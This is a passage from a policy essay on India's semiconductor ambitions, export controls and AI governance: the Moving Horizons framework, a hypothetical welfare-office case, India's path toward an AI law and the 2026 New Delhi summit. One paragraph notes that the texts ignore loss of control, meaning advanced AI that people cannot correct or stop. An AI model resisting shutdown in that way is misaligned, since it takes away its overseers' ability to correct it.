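The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could import. It exempted close allies such as Japan and Australia. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Still, India had learned that its place in the Quad and iCET didn't guarantee it the same access as an ally. Patil's chapter came out six months later and doesn't mention the rule.

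Another American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use American AI chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An Indian operator with a large Chinese customer may therefore need an American licence. The rule should have little effect on the about 45,000 graphics processors (the chips used for most AI work) that the Indian government makes available to researchers and start-ups in India. The government calls this pool "sovereign", although the United States can set conditions on the hardware in it.

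China also has export controls. Participants in the 2024 meeting that led to the Pacific Forum volume discussed its restrictions on gallium, germanium and graphite, and expected tit-for-tat restrictions between China and the United States to escalate. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Indian carmakers soon warned of shortages. Gallium matters to India's chip programme because one of the 12 approved projects will make gallium nitride displays at Dholera, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium.

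### Controls as a threat and as protection

In the 2022 essay for the Observer Research Foundation, Patil and Mishra complain that countries increasingly use export controls, entity lists (blacklists of foreign companies) and localisation to secure critical technologies for themselves. They write that these steps often create export monopolies and "destabilise trade and international order". Writing alone in 2025, Patil presents India's controls as a way to protect the country and uphold international stability, and doesn't mention the earlier criticism.

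The two views are partly compatible. The essay says "often", which leaves room for good controls, and it objects to countries that use controls to gain an advantage. The SCOMET list mainly exists to keep dangerous technology from dangerous buyers, and India coordinates much of it with other countries. The list also does little harm to world trade, because few countries depend on India for the goods on it. This last point would be weaker if India became the chip hub Patil hopes for.

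Patil's views on localisation are harder to reconcile. The essay lists it among the destabilising measures, but the chapter describes with approval subsidies for domestic plants and preference in public purchasing. Patil could reply that a latecomer needs such help and that everyone's supply would be safer if more countries made chips. That argument is reasonable, but other governments can make it too, and Washington likewise defends its chip controls as protecting national security.

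Patil needs a test he could apply to every country. One candidate is whether a control is narrow and predictable. The intra-company permit does fairly well because its conditions are public, although officials can refuse it "for any reason". The investment rule does worse because it covers whole countries and every industry. Industry representatives at the 2024 meeting similarly warned that hasty restrictions could do more harm than good. Some participants wanted countries to agree on a baseline, which would fit well with Patil's proposal to harmonise technology rules in the region.

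### Whether India can become a chip hub

Bhardwaj lists earlier Indian attempts to build a chip industry in 1983, 2007 and 2012, and says that all of them "came to naught". The present attempt has already gone further, with several plants in production. But its packaging plants need wafers from fabs abroad, and a fab needs a steady supply of very pure chemicals and gases. Moneycontrol's *Semiconductor Mission* (2026) called the supply of materials, equipment, skilled workers and power India's real remaining challenge.

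At Dholera, India is trying to build that supply without China. Japan's Fujifilm plans to invest about 7 billion rupees in a materials plant there, and Sumitomo Chemical, also Japanese, will supply light-sensitive chemicals and acids, according to Webindia123. But avoiding China altogether is hard. The Chinese company Wingtech bought another partner, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, in 2019. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions in 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's packaging plant in China, and carmakers elsewhere ran short of simple chips. Packaging plants in India could reduce that risk, which makes them useful even if they are less impressive than fabs.

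Bhardwaj mainly argues that India's foreign policy limits how far it can go in semiconductors. Washington wants chipmaking to leave China but has little preference about where it moves, and by late 2024 it had signed chip partnerships with seven other new entrants, including Vietnam and Indonesia. Washington has shared its best technology with treaty allies, which India won't become. India's quarrel with China keeps out Chinese investment that Malaysia, for example, can accept. India is also poorly connected to East Asia, where most of the industry is.

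Some of this looks too pessimistic now. India has joined Pax Silica, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, agreed in May 2026 to supply technology for Dholera. But Dholera will use old nodes, which the United States has little reason to withhold from a friendly country. Bhardwaj expects trouble when India asks for advanced nodes, especially if it won't follow Western controls on Russia. In 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, DGFT's notice on intra-company transfers listed Russia as an approved destination. Russia was listed because it belongs to Wassenaar, and the listing doesn't show that India was sending it chips, but it could still worry an American official deciding what to share with India.

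The point about East Asia also counts against Patil's plan for India to lead a regional technology dialogue. According to Bhardwaj, India refused to join the region's main trade agreement in 2019, and in 2021 it opposed including ASEAN in a supply-chain initiative with Japan and Australia. He thinks the lack of closer ties with East Asia is the one limit India can do much about, and he counts its semiconductor partnership with Singapore as a start toward building them.

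## India's role in AI governance beside the United States, Europe and China

India has to import its most advanced chips, and Patil and his co-authors worry that it will also depend on others for its AI rules. *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024) describes the United States and China as leading in AI development, the European Union as leading in regulation, and developing countries as mostly supplying data. Companies discuss regulation with the EU and ignore most other governments. EU rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so an Indian start-up may have to follow rules that its own government had no part in writing.

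It is hard to tell how much of this argument is Patil's. Saran and colleagues explain in a footnote that the report grew out of a keynote Saran, the president of ORF, gave at Stanford in April 2024.

### Why Moving Horizons distrusts ethical principles

When a product injures someone, a court usually looks for a defect and for a person who should have foreseen the injury. AI makes both harder to identify, because developers can't fully predict what a model will do and several companies may contribute to the finished service. Saran and colleagues fear that companies will use this uncertainty to create an "invisible safe harbour" and deny responsibility for any harm. They cite Google, which does not claim to own what its generative AI produces, but this is weak evidence because a company can give up the copyright in a text and still owe damages for the harm it does. The lack of settled law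 on liability is better evidence.

They argue that governments have mostly responded with non-binding ethical principles, which they call "toothless". Some principles also conflict in practice, as when developers must both protect privacy and collect data that represents everyone.

They also criticise the Council of Europe's AI treaty, adopted in May 2024, which is legally binding but, in their view, sets few clear duties and leaves out liability. By their standard, a good rule has to specify who must do what and who is liable if they don't, which Patil's own later proposals fail to do.

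### How the framework would work

Moving Horizons combines the existing ideas of risk-based and responsive regulation. Risk-based regulation concentrates on the most likely or most severe harms. In responsive regulation, which the report takes from the Australian scholar John Braithwaite, a regulator begins with support and persuasion and gets tougher only if they fail.

Regulators would start by identifying a problem, the people it affects and the government department that should deal with it. They would then map the risks and their causes, and divide responsibility among the companies and others involved. Next, governments, businesses, users and academics would agree on standards and compliance guidance for companies, and revise both as the technology changes.

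The last part is "networked escalation". A company first regulates itself. If that fails, an industry or professional body steps in, then a government regulator, and the final step is to shut the system down. The threat of the later steps should make companies cooperate early, as long as they believe the government can carry it out.

This design suits a country with few specialist regulators, because industry bodies do some of the regulating. But a body such as NASSCOM represents the companies it would have to discipline. The government would also need a lot of expertise to spot risks and assign responsibility. In his 2025 chapter for Manantan and colleagues, Patil cites two indexes, which rank India 10th in the world for AI capacity and 40th for government readiness for AI.

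Saran and colleagues propose a testing process for AI modelled on the one for COVID-19 vaccines. Developers would first try a system in a sandbox, a controlled setting where mistakes do little damage, and then test it on a large population before they could sell it. They argue that if companies could test vaccines properly during a deadly pandemic, they can test AI properly too.

Comparing AI testing to vaccine trials is useful but incomplete. A vaccine trial has a clear measure of success, such as how many volunteers fall ill, and tests the same product that patients later receive. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. The report also doesn't discuss consent or the ability to opt out, without which "population-scale testing" could expose millions of people to a faulty system.

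Regular audits would partly address the problem of AI models changing over time. Saran and colleagues want them done annually or periodically, like financial audits, with records that let an auditor trace how a system was built and used. They admit that auditors still lack common standards.

### A foreign model in an Indian welfare office

In a hypothetical case that does not come from Moving Horizons, an Indian state hires a local contractor to check applications for subsidised food. The contractor's software sends each application to a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) that an American company runs on servers in the United States.

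A simpler system has already failed in a similar way. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, recounts how Telangana's Samagra Vedika platform confused a dead rickshaw puller with a car owner who had a similar name. The rickshaw puller's widow lost her family's subsidised rice. The platform wrongly excluded others too, and the families had to prove they were poor enough for help.

Under Moving Horizons, the new system might go through these steps:

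1. The state's food department and the central IT ministry define the problem, which is that the software may cut off families who qualify for food.
2. They map the likely errors. One cause could be names that people spell differently in Telugu, Urdu and English. They also decide whether the developer, the contractor or the department answers for a mistake. The framework tells them to decide this but gives no rule for doing so.
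3. The contractor tests the software on old applications whose correct outcome is known. It then runs the software in one district, where officials check every refusal, before the state extends it. Auditors test it again each year and whenever the American company updates the model.
4. If the errors continue, the contractor gets a chance to fix them. An industry body investigates next, then a government regulator, and finally someone orders a shutdown.

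The state government could order its departments to stop using the software, which would work if the contract allowed it and enough officials could still process applications by hand. The central government could try to block the model across India, as it blocked TikTok in 2020. But the law it used against TikTok is meant for threats such as those to national security and public order, and doesn't fit wrongful refusals of rice well.

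Only the American company, or an American authority with power over it, could switch off the model itself. Either could also cut off the Indian service even if India wanted to keep it.

Hosting the model in India would help, because Indian courts would have more power over machines in the country. Patil's chapter mentions Google's plan for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Better still, the state could download an open-weight model and run it on public hardware. Officials could then turn off their copy, and no foreign company could withdraw it, though the state would have to maintain it. This would give India modest independence, but Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that complete AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations.

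A more basic difficulty is that Saran and colleagues write mainly about restraining large companies, but in this case a government department refuses the food, and governments also control the top of the escalation ladder. Pattanaik similarly complains that almost all of India's current rules target platforms and private companies, and he wants a law that holds the state to the same standard as business. Moving Horizons would be stronger with an independent regulator or a right of appeal to the courts.

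### Patil's position in 2025

Writing alone in November 2025, Patil noted that India had no comprehensive AI law and relied instead on government programmes, state-level initiatives and work with technology companies. He emphasises Responsible AI, a set of principles that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, set out in 2021. The principles are safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection of positive human values.

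Patil pairs these with "AI for social impact", the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, education and training. He cites $7.73 billion of private AI investment over a decade as evidence that Indian companies are interested, but he doesn't say how much of it went to social uses.

Patil also describes a March 2024 advisory in which the IT ministry told companies to warn Indian users about untested or unreliable models and to label AI-generated content that could mislead people. He leaves out the first version, issued earlier that month. Pattanaik recalls that it required companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models. The ministry dropped that requirement about two weeks later, after the industry protested. The episode would have been a useful test of Moving Horizons, because the government started near the top of the ladder and soon had to move down it.

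Patil recommends that India press other countries to adopt "specific baseline principles" for developing and using AI, especially generative AI, which he thinks has the most potential for misuse. He again relies on India's role as a bridge between the Global North and South. He doesn't list the principles. The seven principles from 2021 are obvious candidates, but most governments already endorse something like them.

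### From toothless principles to a cornerstone

Patil and his co-authors dismissed non-binding principles as toothless in Moving Horizons (2024), but in a 2025 chapter he wanted India to advance "normative principles as the cornerstone of AI governance". The chapter doesn't cite Moving Horizons or explain the change, and it has no equivalent of the earlier work's audits or escalation ladder.

The two positions can be partly reconciled. Saran and colleagues wanted principles to guide rule-making and objected when governments used them as a substitute for it. Patil may also expect rules to follow, since a cornerstone is only a starting point. And he was writing about cooperation in the Indo-Pacific, where India can't impose penalties on other governments and shared principles may be the most it can get.

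Co-authorship may also explain some of the difference. The criticism of the Council of Europe treaty is based on an earlier article by Nandi, and the vaccine model comes from one by Saran, Flavia Alves and Vera Songwe. Patil may never have held these views as strongly as his co-authors did.

Still, the 2025 proposal fails the 2024 test because it doesn't specify who must do what, or what happens to a company that ignores the principles. Patil could have fixed this by asking countries to agree on one or two duties, such as an independent audit before a government uses AI to decide who gets welfare.

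The two texts also cover different harms. Moving Horizons discusses biased hiring and credit decisions, liability, copyright, military AI and the concentration of data and computing power in a few American companies. The 2025 chapter focuses more on deepfakes, misinformation and election interference. It mentions accountability and unbiased data but drops the argument about market concentration, one of the best reasons for developing countries to want a say in AI rules.

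Neither text deals with loss of control, the danger that people become unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system. Moving Horizons mentions increasingly autonomous AI, but in a passage about who owns an AI system's inventions. It also assumes, in its shutdown step, that the system will stop when ordered to. This omission is serious, and the topic was not obscure. Governments had already discussed extreme risks from advanced AI at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in 2023.

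### American, European and Chinese rules

Of the four powers, only the European Union has a general AI law. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses, some of which don't apply yet. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. Authorities can fine companies and order dangerous systems off the market. But the EU has been trying to make the law easier to follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving its AI Office more central oversight, partly to reduce bureaucracy, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

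China has separate rules for particular technologies. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep forbidden political content out of it. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also submit to a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can block foreign services that break the rules.

The United States has no general federal AI law, but some states have their own. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The US government also promotes American technology abroad. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, its officials presented US chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Saran and colleagues would probably see this as more of the dependence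 they warn about.

Moving Horizons is closest to the European approach, because both sort risks by severity and let authorities stop a system. But Saran and colleagues want regulators to adapt faster, and they note that countries differ in how much risk they accept. Patil's 2025 chapter is closer to the voluntary cooperation that Washington will accept internationally.

India's binding rules on AI are narrow. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours to remove deepfakes and other AI-generated content that a court or competent authority flags. In form, a rule that covers one technology and that a ministry can issue quickly looks more like Chinese practice than like the EU's AI Act, though India's courts and elections make the comparison unfair in other respects. But Pattanaik rightly objects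 that Parliament never voted on these rules and that a ministry can reverse them as easily as it made them.

### India's turn towards a law

India's IT ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Patil's chapter, published the same month, discusses only a preparatory report from January. The guidelines set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that they also propose an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute, and recommend that officials look for gaps in existing laws on matters such as liability and copyright. In December the government told Parliament that India didn't need a single AI law at that stage.

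This was close to Patil's position, but the government has since moved towards a separate AI law. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said the time had probably come to consider separate legislation. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Two weeks later he said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

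On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models. Patil's statement that India has no comprehensive AI law therefore remains true. However, the government has been moving from principles towards law, whereas Patil moved from law towards principles between 2024 and 2025. Ministers looking for a design for the new law would find more in Moving Horizons than in the chapter.

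### The AI Impact Summit and India as a bridge

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. Patil had predicted only that the summit would highlight some of the Responsible AI principles.

The summit was more successful diplomatically. Singh and colleagues report that 92 countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration, including China and Russia. The United States and Britain also signed, after refusing to sign the statement from the previous summit in Paris. This support is the best evidence so far for Patil's claim that India can build consensus among very different governments.

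The summit's declaration contains only voluntary commitments. It refers to "secure and trusted" AI and never uses the word "safety", whereas Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration. Patil had hoped the summit would promote a list of principles that began with "safety and reliability", so his modest prediction was only partly right. A working group did propose an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing AI in the Global South, which could become more useful than the declaration if countries fund it.

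Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. The second commitment addresses the complaint in Moving Horizons that developers train AI mostly on English. Better testing could also have caught the spelling errors in the welfare example. However, the companies face no penalty if they do nothing.

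India has succeeded in bringing the concerns of developing countries to richer ones. Access to computing power, local languages and practical uses dominated the summit's agenda. Some Americans saw the summit this way beforehand. In *Event Recap*, written after an event that Google sponsored, Omaar and Kertai (2026) urged Washington to take part because emerging economies would judge the United States by how it behaved there. India has had less success in getting powerful countries or companies to accept obligations.

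India's commercial interests may also make it a less neutral bridge. Patil's ORF colleagues Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) suggest in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* that India should test AI applications at home and export the successful ones across the Global South. This makes business sense, but India would then be selling AI to countries whose rules it was helping to write. Bangladesh or Kenya could come to see Indian companies much as Saran and colleagues see American ones. Patil doesn't consider this possibility, and he doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the final guidelines or the summit's outcome.
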